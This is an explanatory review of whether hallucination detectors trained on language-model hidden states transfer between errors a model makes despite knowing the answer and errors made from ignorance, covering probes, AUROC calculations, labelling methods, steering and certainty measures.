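# Do hallucination detectors carry over between errors a model makes despite knowing the answer and errors it makes from ignorance?

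## Two kinds of wrong answer and how a detector reads them

Language models such as Llama and Mistral write text by predicting it piece by piece, and some of what they write is false. Researchers call this hallucination, but the word has no settled meaning. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 frameworks for it. Most tests of detectors need a narrow definition, in which a hallucination is a factually wrong answer that a model gives to a question with a known correct answer. A detector is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong, and many detectors use the numbers a model computes internally while it answers.

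Mistral-7B-v0.3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, correctly places the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when the question follows three ordinary examples of correctly answered questions. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt to an instruction to be factual and precise, a single example and the same question, and the model answered "Pacific Ocean". Nothing in the new prompt was false or misleading. Llama-3.1-8B made the same kind of error on the national animal of Greenland, changing its correct answer, the polar bear, to the Arctic fox.

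*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston must still produce a next word, so it names a plausible city, such as Portland. Rewording the prompt will not help, because the model has no better answer to give.

The Java Trench answer is a knowledge-present error because the model answers the question correctly under other, similar prompts. The Portland answer is a knowledge-absent error, which means that the model fails the question in every check of its knowledge. The labelling procedure determines how many checks to run and how to treat questions that a model gets right only sometimes. When Simhi and colleagues added a line asking for factual answers regardless of any problems in the text, it repaired between 9% and 51% of knowledge-present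 errors, depending on the model, the question set and the original prompt, but never more than 3.2% of knowledge-absent ones. A model that lacks the fact needs a search engine or permission to abstain.

### What a model computes on the way to an answer

These models are transformers, which cut their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then revises the list in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses two models of typical dimensions, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. Both have 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers.

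A layer makes its revision in two parts, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write as a sum:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, it takes a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones only, so the hidden state at the last token of a question can draw on the whole question. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each token separately. After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and starts again.

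A model stores what it has learned about Barack Obama in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. To answer a question, it has to retrieve the fact from them. Geva and colleagues traced how this happens in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using only prompts that the models completed correctly. Early MLPs add many facts related to the subject to the last token of its name. Information about which fact is needed then moves to the prompt's last position, and in the upper layers attention copies the matching fact there from the subject. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer dropped by up to 60%.

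Models differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in factual recall in GPT-type models but finds factual associations concentrated more in attention in the Qwen family. The best layer for a detector in one model may therefore not be the best in another.

The model has almost nothing to recall about Brenda Johnston. It can recall where the Java Trench is, since it names the right ocean under another prompt. So there is reason to expect the hidden states in the two cases to differ in ways unrelated to whether the final answer is true.

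### The probe

The commonest detector of this kind is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. A linear probe is one line of arithmetic:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For a hidden state of only three numbers, h = (0.4, 0.1, 1.0), with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.3, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.9. If a higher score means "more suspect", this answer looks somewhat suspect. Some probes add a sigmoid, a function that converts any score to a number between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as a probability. It turns 0.9 into about 0.71.

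To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until wrong answers score high and right ones low. Simhi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two labels. They used up to 1,000 examples of each label, 70% for training and the rest for testing. Azaria and Mitchell instead trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with three layers.

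The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction an answer lies. The fitting procedure uses only two sets of examples, right answers and wrong ones, and picks the direction that best separates them. If most of the wrong answers concern obscure people and places, a direction that tracks obscurity will do nearly as well as one that tracks falsehood, and the training score alone will not show which one the probe has found.

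### Computing an AUROC by hand

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The following example uses six answers with invented scores.

| Question | Model's answer | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Brenda Johnston born? | Portland | wrong | 2.1 |
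| What is the population of Tiztoutine, a small Moroccan town? | a guessed figure | wrong | 1.7 |
| What is the capital of South Carolina? | Columbia | correct | 0.9 |
| What is the capital of Connecticut? | Hartford | correct | 0.4 |
| The Java Trench is part of which ocean? | Pacific Ocean | wrong | 0.2 |
| Which element has the symbol H? | Hydrogen | correct | −0.5 |

Three wrong and three correct answers make nine pairs. The Portland answer and the guessed population each score higher than all three correct answers, while the Java Trench answer scores higher only than hydrogen. The detector therefore orders 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 of the 9 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A tie would count as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gets 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

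AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, so it needs no threshold, whereas accuracy does. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, Azaria and Mitchell's best classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 64% at the standard threshold, because it labelled too many sentences true. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare errors are. When nearly all answers are correct, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still raise mostly false alarms.

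### Which token to read

A generated answer contains many tokens, and each has a hidden state at every layer. Earlier studies mostly used the hidden state at the last token of the answer or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues compared these positions with the "exact answer tokens", which determine whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Hartford. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7b-instruct scored an AUROC of 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the exact answer. For Llama-3-8b-instruct, the gain was smaller, from 0.81 to 0.83.

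The same probe method reached 0.76 on Mistral-7b-instruct at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the hidden state at that point reflects the model's general ability to answer the question, so the probe's output is closer to a prediction than to a judgment of the answer. That prediction could come simply from the model recognising that a name is unfamiliar, but it need not. Simhi and colleagues also trained probes at the last token of the question, and these could predict some errors the model made despite knowing the answer, in prompts that already contained a few wrong answers.

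### The early belief in a general sign of truth

Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers took results like these as evidence that models represent truth itself. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued for this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using a method that needs no labels. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and searched for a direction that gives the statements probabilities of being true that add up to one but are not both one half. Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for taking the answer the model favoured.

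The finding looked general because of transfer, where a detector trained on one collection of examples works on another. A direction found on Amazon product reviews did as well across the other datasets, on average, as directions found on those datasets. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a representation of truth that is independent of the task. They added that the model must be able to judge the input and must actually be judging it. When the question is about Brenda Johnston, the model does not meet the first requirement.

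Azaria and Mitchell also gave a reason to expect such a representation. A model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" will predict the next sentence better if it represents the statement as false, because a correction is likely to follow. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a detector on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, using the best layer of each. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, also found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers. *LLM Factoscope* (2024) reported over 96% accuracy at telling factual from non-factual output on its own dataset.

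The evidence was real but limited, because the models had not written most of the statements. Azaria and Mitchell made most of the false ones by swapping entries in tables ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They meant the statements to cover information in the models' training data, so the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. Whether a detector can catch a model's own mistakes, and which ones, is a separate question, and accuracy fell on the sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote.

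Orgad and colleagues then tested transfer more severely by training probes on each of ten datasets, from trivia to arithmetic to film reviews, and testing them on all the others. Most results for Mistral-7b-instruct were above 0.5, as the general view predicts. But a baseline that used only the model's output scores, without its hidden states, did about as well in most cases. The probes beat that baseline mainly when the two tasks called on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. There could still be a shared sign of truth within factual question answering, which includes both the Java Trench and Brenda Johnston examples.

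### A sign of falsehood or a sign of ignorance

Cheang and colleagues argue that detectors work on factual questions because hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. Barack Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text. A model can use that link to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but the same link can lead it to say, wrongly, that he was born there. If recall works the same way in both cases, the hidden states may not help much in telling the true answer from the false one. Cheang and colleagues call the false answer an associated hallucination. The term applies whether or not the model knows the correct birthplace, so it overlaps with "knowledge-present error" but doesn't mean the same thing.

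A detector that has learned a sign of ignorance rather than falsehood will flag "Portland" but accept "Pacific Ocean". A pooled score can easily hide this. In the invented scores above, the two knowledge-absent errors have an AUROC of 1 and the Java Trench error has 0.33 against the same three correct answers, yet the pooled AUROC is 0.78. The larger the share of test-set errors that come from ignorance, the higher such a detector's pooled AUROC.

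There is evidence that hidden states hold more than this. Orgad and colleagues had Mistral-7b-instruct answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. On TriviaQA, some of the largest gains in accuracy, sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points, came on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. A probe that detected only how familiar the subject was could not have picked out the right answers, because the subject is the same in all 30.

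Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that both readings may be partly right. In 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, they blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's output changed. It changed for some answers; for others it stayed the same, apparently because the probe was relying on the answer's own wording. The answers for which it changed tended to concern popular subjects and to be correct more often, while the rest tended to concern obscure subjects. A probe may therefore use different evidence depending on whether the model knows the fact.

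These accounts predict different outcomes when a researcher trains a detector on one kind of error and tests it on the other. If the detector picks up a general sign of falsehood, it should work on both kinds, whichever it was trained on. If it picks up ignorance, it should do well on knowledge-absent errors and stay near 0.5 on knowledge-present ones. If each kind of error leaves its own trace, the detector should do well on the kind it was trained on and score much lower on the other.

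## Deciding which errors count as knowledge-present

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 first authors of hallucination papers which distinctions matter most for sorting a model's errors. Nineteen picked knowledge availability, meaning whether the model lacks the fact or misapplies it. Researchers agree less on how to tell which is the case. They can't read a fact directly out of a model's weights, so they infer what the model knows from its answers or from what happens inside it as it answers, and different methods can put the same error into opposite groups.

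### Six answers to one question

Simhi and colleagues place a model's knowledge of a fact on a scale, from no link between the question and its correct answer to a strong link, and study only the two ends. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Put three correctly answered example questions in front of the test question and let the model write up to five tokens.
2. Collect six answers this way. One is greedy, meaning that the model always picks the most probable next token. The other five use sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which lets in some randomness.
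3. Count the answers that match the reference answer exactly. Six out of six means that the model knows the fact. None out of six means that it does not, and its wrong answers are knowledge-absent errors. Drop the question if the count is anything from one to five.
4. Ask each known question again under an altered prompt. A wrong answer is now a knowledge-present error, and a right one joins the set of correct answers used for comparison.

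*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Llama-3.1-8B knew 66.0% of the TriviaQA answers and did not know 30.6%, and the other 3.4% fell in between. On Natural Questions, it knew 30.8% and did not know 64.4%, with 4.8% in between. Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results.

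Knowledge-present errors are rare, so dropping even 3–5% of the questions can matter. For Llama on TriviaQA, the procedure drops 816 questions, nearly as many as the roughly 840 knowledge-present errors the model makes when a prompt tells it to be truthful. The dropped questions involve half-known facts, which are a likely source of mistakes in ordinary use.

The altered prompts range from ordinary requests to openly misleading ones. The percentages below are the lowest and highest among the three models.

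| Setting | What comes before the question | Errors on known TriviaQA questions | Errors on known Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A plain request for help, or a carefully written instruction to be accurate | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | One of ten short instructions to give exact, factual answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A plea for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
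| Alice and Bob | A story, with typing errors, about two students who need only a pass mark | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | Three example questions with wrong answers, such as "Helium" for the element H | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Every setting except snowballing also includes one correctly answered example. Annotators rated a sample of the realistic prompts as neutral.

The prompt changes which questions a model gets wrong. Simhi and colleagues found that, for the same model, two settings shared only 29% to 47% of the errors that occurred in either. "Knowledge-present" therefore describes an answer to a particular prompt, and the same question may not produce such an error after a small edit to that prompt. Errors from different settings still seem to have something in common. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a probe trained on one of the settings in *HACK* lost less than 5% when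 tested on another. However, all of these errors are induced, and Simhi and colleagues warn that errors in natural use may have different triggers and properties.

### Blocking attention to the subject

Cheang and colleagues ask each question only once. They take facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database. They turn each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", which the model completes using greedy decoding. A program compares the name or date in the answer with the reference. If they don't match, a second language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judges whether they mean the same thing.

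They then sort the wrong answers by how much each depends on the subject. They run the prompt again while blocking attention from the subject's tokens, the same kind of intervention that Geva and colleagues used on correct answers. If the answer came from what the model has recalled about the person, the probabilities for the next token should change a great deal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the change. Let P be the probabilities in the normal run, Q those in the blocked run and M their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

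JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) log₂[P(t)/M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂[Q(t)/M(t)]

where the sums run over every token t in the vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two runs have no possible token in common.

The threshold is the average divergence for the model's correct answers. A wrong answer is an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the threshold, and unassociated otherwise. Of the 8,787 errors that Llama-3-8B made, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. Mistral-7B-v0.3 made 1,284 associated and 7,655 unassociated errors.

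An average is a demanding threshold because some correct answers, possibly more than half, must fall below it, even though the model presumably recalled those facts from what it knew about the person. The unassociated group can therefore include errors that depend on the subject about as much as many correct answers do. A lower threshold, such as the tenth percentile of correct answers, would reclassify some of these errors as associated, so anyone using this method should check how the counts change with the threshold.

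### Any wording that works

Kim and colleagues take a question the model answered wrongly and check whether any equivalent prompt produces the correct answer. They ask the question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings, none of which adds a hint. If at least one combination yields the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The term comes from a psychology puzzle in which people say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If no answer is right but at least one amounts to "I don't know", they label it expressed uncertainty and do not count it as hallucination.

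More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because later wrong answers don't cancel an earlier correct one. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model lacks the fact. As the number of paraphrases grew, the share of confabulations that changed label levelled off at around a fifth. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all 30, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.8. Kim and colleagues recommend ten paraphrases as a default, greedy or nearly greedy decoding, and a plot showing that the labels have stabilized for the dataset being used.

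The instructions matter more than the number of paraphrases. On questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 62% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%, but hardly changed the share of semantic illusions. Permitting abstention during labelling may therefore leave almost no confident knowledge-absent errors to test a detector on.

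A model's confidence cannot replace the knowledge check either. Simhi and colleagues found that 9% to 43% of knowledge-present errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, questions and certainty measure.

When a question needs more than one fact, it helps to test each fact separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) does this for questions that require a choice between two candidates. One check question covers the fact that rules out the wrong candidate, and another covers the fact that fits the right one. A Claude model in a setting called "Claude-low" answered both checks correctly for 76% of the questions but chose wrongly on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of all its errors, while complete ignorance of both facts accounted for at most 5.5%. In these cases the model failed to combine facts it has, but the errors do not fit the definition of knowledge-present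 used here, because the model never answered the full question correctly.

### The Java Trench under each procedure

Simhi and colleagues count Mistral-7B-v0.3 as knowing where the Java Trench is because it named the Indian Ocean in all six answers. Its answer of "Pacific Ocean" under the truthful prompt therefore counts as a knowledge-present error.

Cheang and colleagues would measure how much "Pacific" depended on the words "Java Trench". Nobody has published that measurement, so the numbers here are invented, with all other answers counted as a single alternative. Suppose the probability of "Pacific" is 0.8 normally and 0.1 with the subject blocked. The divergence is then about 0.40. If the average divergence for correct answers is 0.30, the error is associated. But the model might favour the largest ocean whichever trench it is asked about. If blocking the subject lowered the probability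 only from 0.8 to 0.7, the divergence would be about 0.01 and the error would be unassociated, although the model knows the right ocean in both cases.

For Kim and colleagues, the label depends on which prompt counts as the original. If it is the truthful prompt, the error is a semantic illusion when a differently worded prompt gets the model to answer "Indian Ocean". If it is the plain question and the model answers that correctly, there is no error to label, so the question is excluded.

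The same thing would happen to many other questions. Simhi and colleagues collect knowledge-present errors only from questions that a model reliably gets right under an ordinary prompt, and Kim and colleagues set most such questions aside as correct. The models are much less reliable on the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues keep, where the median share of paraphrases answered correctly was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If six answers were independent tries with a 17% chance each of being right, the model would have about a one-in-three chance of getting all six wrong and almost no chance of getting all six right. The six-answer check would therefore discard the question or call the error knowledge-absent.

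This helps explain why estimates of the share of errors made despite knowledge differ so much. Semantic illusions make up 62% of errors in the figures above. On TriviaQA with the truthful prompt, Llama-3.1-8B makes roughly 840 knowledge-present errors, which are about 10% of the total when added to its 7,356 unknown questions. The questions and prompts also differ, so not all of the gap comes from the definitions, but either percentage is hard to interpret without the rule used to classify the errors.

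The looser rule can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model that does not know an answer has a 1% chance of guessing it on each try, it has a 26% chance of guessing it at least once in 30 independent tries. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the correct answer more probable on average. This guards against paraphrases that hint at the answer, but the model could still guess correctly by chance.

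### Why "associated" does not mean "knowledge-present"

Attention blocking measures where a wrong answer came from, and re-asking measures whether the model can produce the right one. An error can therefore have any of four combinations of results on the two tests.

| | Associated: depends strongly on the subject | Unassociated: depends weakly on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge-present:** correct under other prompts | Obama "was born in Chicago", from a model that otherwise says Honolulu | The Java Trench is in the "Pacific", from a model that favours the Pacific for any trench |
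| **Knowledge-absent:** never correct in the checks | A famous footballer's father is named as the footballer's manager | Brenda Johnston was born in "Portland" |

The footballer example is hard to classify. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about a player, none of which name the player's father. When asked for the father's name, the model gives one that often appears beside the player's. Blocking the player's name would change the output sharply, so the error counts as associated, but rewording the question won't recover a name the model never learned.

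The earlier paper by Simhi and colleagues contains a likely real example. They asked Gemma-2-9B for the longest-serving captain of Manchester United, and it answered Roy Keane instead of Bryan Robson, both under the ordinary prompt and after examples with wrong answers. The knowledge check classed the error as knowledge-absent. Keane did captain the club, so the answer probably depends on what the model has learned about the club, though nobody has measured this.

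The data of Cheang and colleagues may contain many errors of this sort, since a model can know a lot about a well-known person but not their parents' names. No published study appears to have labelled the same errors both ways, so nobody knows how many of their 1,406 associated errors in Llama-3-8B are knowledge-present. Finding out would take only six more answers to each question and a few paraphrases. Until someone does this, a detector's poor score on associated hallucinations is only indirect evidence about knowledge-present errors.

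### How far to trust the labels

Simhi and colleagues tested whether their knowledge check depends on arbitrary settings. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, they compared eight configurations that varied the example questions, the temperature, the number of answers or the answer length. Average agreement between pairs of configurations was 93.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 92.7% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 92.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, for pairs in which one configuration had no example questions.

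These figures are a little less impressive when compared with chance. Two sets of random labels in Llama's proportions on TriviaQA would agree on 53% of the questions. None of the eight configurations reworded the question itself, the change that turned about a fifth of confabulations into semantic illusions. Agreement also shows only that the labels are stable, and a stable check can still miss knowledge. Simhi and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes encode a fact but consistently fail to output it.

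Their other check does not rely on agreement. Steering changes a model's hidden states while it answers:

new state = old state + α × (average state for correct answers − average state for wrong answers)

The number α sets the steering strength. Simhi and colleagues computed the averages at the last token of the answer and applied the change to the 48 attention heads (parallel units inside attention layers) that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They did this separately for each kind of error. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should help only when the model already has the answer.

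On TriviaQA it corrected 13–21% of knowledge-present errors and 5–7% of knowledge-absent ones. The gap was widest for Gemma-2-9B with realistic prompts (21.2% versus 4.7%) and narrowest for Llama-3.1-8B with the Alice and Bob story (13.4% versus 7.5%). It corrected a larger share of knowledge-present errors for every model and setting, which matches the earlier result that a corrective instruction repairs many knowledge-present errors but hardly any others.

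This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but much weaker evidence that any single label is correct. Steering left about four in five knowledge-present errors uncorrected. Errors were also placed in that group because a change of prompt had made a correct answer wrong, so almost any disturbance might change some of them back. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

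Some knowledge-absent errors may be mislabelled, since steering corrected some of them. In their earlier paper, Simhi and colleagues attributed the few that an instruction corrected to mislabelling. If this also explains the steering results, and steering works equally well wherever the model has the fact, then 22% (4.7/21.2) of Gemma's knowledge-absent errors in the realistic setting have the wrong label, as do 56% of Llama's in the Alice and Bob setting. Lucky changes of guess would make these estimates too high, and facts that resist steering would make them too low. The same calculation for the corrective instruction gives only 8% for Llama with truthful prompts on TriviaQA. The true rate of mislabelling is unknown but unlikely to be zero.

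### What mislabelling does to a transfer result

Because AUROC averages over the wrong answers, mislabelled errors shift it in proportion to their number. If a fraction c of the errors in a test set really belong to the other kind, and score like typical errors of that kind, then

observed AUROC = (1 − c) × AUROC on the intended kind + c × AUROC on the other kind

The invented scores below show the effect when a fifth of the errors labelled knowledge-present are really knowledge-absent.

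| Detector trained on | True knowledge-present errors | True knowledge-absent errors | Mixture of 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-present errors | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Knowledge-absent errors | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Transfer gap | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The detector trained on errors from ignorance now seems to transfer better than it does, and the measured transfer gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.14. The same labelling mistakes in the training data will usually shrink the gap further, because each detector then learns partly from the other kind of error. A small measured gap may therefore mean that both detectors use a general sign of falsehood, or only that the labels are poor. Random mislabelling is a less likely explanation for a large gap.

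Correct answers marked as wrong pull every detector's score towards 0.5. Exact matching rejects right answers in an unexpected form, and knowledge-present errors are so rare that a few such cases matter. If a model gets 4% of known questions wrong under an altered prompt, and matching wrongly rejects another 1%, a fifth of the apparent errors are correct answers. Simhi and colleagues inspected 40 answers marked as hallucinations and found one that was essentially right, but a sample that small is compatible with a rate as high as 13%.

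Dropping the half-known questions has the opposite effect to mixing the labels. It leaves only the clearest cases of each kind, so the measured gap may be larger than the gap a detector would show on all of a model's errors.

The safest labels for a transfer test use the strictest criterion from each re-asking procedure. An error counts as knowledge-present only if the model answers correctly six times out of six, and as knowledge-absent only if it fails all six times and also fails on about ten paraphrases. The questions in between deserve a separate score. Computing the transfer gap at several levels of strictness, from one correct answer in six up to all six, is also worthwhile. The gap is likely to widen somewhat with stricter labels simply because the cases become more extreme, but if it is near zero even with the strictest labels, mislabelling is a poor explanation for the near-zero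 gap.

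## Scoring a detector separately on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues scored the same detectors separately on associated and unassociated hallucinations. Llama-3-8B had completed 12,293 of their sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, 3,506 of them correctly. These facts are easy to check and hard to guess, whereas a model can often infer nationality from the name alone.

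### Six detectors, two kinds of error

For each kind of error, the researchers trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested them on 200 of each, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Three of the six detectors are probes, which read the hidden state at the last token, the hidden state at the end of the person's name, or the attention weights from the last token to the name. Two simpler detectors each use a single number, either the probability of the model's answer or the person's average monthly Wikipedia page views. The sixth samples five answers at a temperature of 0.7 and measures how well they agree in meaning. The researchers used a smaller sample for this detector, with 200 answers per category.

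| Detector (Llama-3-8B) | AUROC on associated hallucinations | AUROC on unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral-7B-v0.3 showed the same pattern, although the paper gives two different sets of scores for some of its detectors.

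Every detector did much worse on associated hallucinations. The smallest drop was 0.22, for the detector based on agreement between samples, and the two single-number detectors fell to chance. A mismatch between training and test data can't explain the probes' low scores, because each probe was trained on 1,000 errors of the same kind it was tested on.

The gap is large enough to matter in practice. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. The corresponding probe for associated errors caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%. With its threshold raised to 0.9, it still flagged 23% of correct answers and caught only 43% of the errors.

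Even the 0.69 may be partly a product of the labels. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Suppose a detector measured only this dependence and rated answers with stronger dependence as more likely to be wrong. It would rank every associated error above every correct answer with below-average dependence. If half the correct answers fall below the average and the other half are indistinguishable from the associated errors on this measure, the detector would score 0.75 with no information about truth. The attention probe probably comes closest to measuring dependence, and it scored only 0.58, so the effect may be small in practice.

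The high scores also need some caution because a count of page views, which requires no access to the model, reached 0.87 on unassociated errors. The last-token probe's 0.93 is a modest gain over this measure of how famous the person is.

### What a pooled score hides

Few papers report a detector's scores separately for each kind of error. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that most measure a single error rate.

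Mixing the two kinds in one test set averages their scores, just as mislabelling does. If both kinds face the same correct answers, then

pooled AUROC = s × AUROC on associated errors + (1 − s) × AUROC on unassociated errors

where s is the share of errors that are associated. In the Llama-3-8B data, s is 1,406/8,787, or 16%. To three decimals, the last-token scores are 0.691 and 0.935, so the pooled score is 0.16 × 0.691 + 0.84 × 0.935, or about 0.90. Most readers would take that as a sign of a good detector.

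The share of each kind of error depends on how popular the subject of the question is. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by popularity. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated, 14% were associated and 52% were correct.

| Questions | Associated share of errors | Pooled AUROC |
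|---|---|---|
| Least popular subjects | 1% | 0.93 |
| All subjects | 16% | 0.90 |
| Most popular subjects | 29% | 0.86 |

These pooled scores are illustrative, because 0.691 and 0.935 come from two separately trained probes. A single probe would have its own pair of scores, and training on a mixture lowered performance on unassociated errors. The calculation also assumes that each score stays the same at every level of popularity, which is doubtful because popularity helps separate unassociated errors from correct answers only when the test includes both famous and obscure people.

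The formula can also be used in reverse to judge a published score. If a detector has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and 16% of the errors are associated, its AUROC on those errors could be anywhere from 0.375 to 1. The lower figure applies if the detector ranks all the other errors perfectly. If the share is 10%, the range is 0 to 1. Knowledge-present errors make up about 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on TriviaQA with truthful prompts, so a pooled score of 0.90 there would be almost no evidence of how well a detector catches them.

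Scoring a detector separately on each kind of error requires enough errors of the rarer kind. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.69 from a single test set of 200 errors and 200 correct answers has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05. With 50 errors, the interval widens to about ±0.09, and adding more correct answers barely narrows it.

### Errors made with high certainty

Answer probability scored 0.49 on associated hallucinations because Llama-3-8B was about as confident in them as in its correct answers. Simhi and colleagues looked for the same problem in errors models make despite knowing the answer, using three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and is low when most of them fall into one group.

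The threshold for each measure minimises the number of certain errors plus the number of uncertain correct answers. It was set using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. This is the stricter choice, because the natural proportions, where errors are rare, gave a lower threshold and more errors counted as certain.

The earlier figure of 9% to 43% of knowledge-present errors comes from the stricter choice. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the figures were 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions by token probability, and 11% and 20% by semantic entropy.

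No threshold separates errors from correct answers perfectly, so a few high-certainty errors would appear even if certainty varied at random. Simhi and colleagues therefore tested whether the same questions produced these errors under different prompts. They compared two groups of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, measuring certainty by token probability. On average, 26% of the high-certainty errors that occurred under either group occurred under both. The overlap was only 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, so high-certainty errors recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict.

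Larger models seem to have the same problem. Gemma-2-27B made its errors with slightly higher certainty than Gemma-2-9B. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made certainty a worse guide to whether an answer is wrong. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of Mistral-Instruct's had 0.9 or more. Similarly, *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors a model repeats every time it samples an answer stay as common or become more common as models grow. Four mainstream types of detector all had clear trouble with these errors.

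### The CM-Score

Simhi and colleagues call a knowledge-present error made with high certainty a case of certainty misalignment, or CM. Their CM-Score measures how many of these errors a method prevents:

CM-Score = certain knowledge-present errors that the method prevents ÷ all certain knowledge-present errors

The score is the fraction of these errors that a method prevents, either by correcting the answer or by withholding it. If a model makes 40 errors and the method prevents 10, the score is 0.25. The strict version includes only errors that all three measures rate as certain, while the flexible version includes any error that at least one measure rates as certain.

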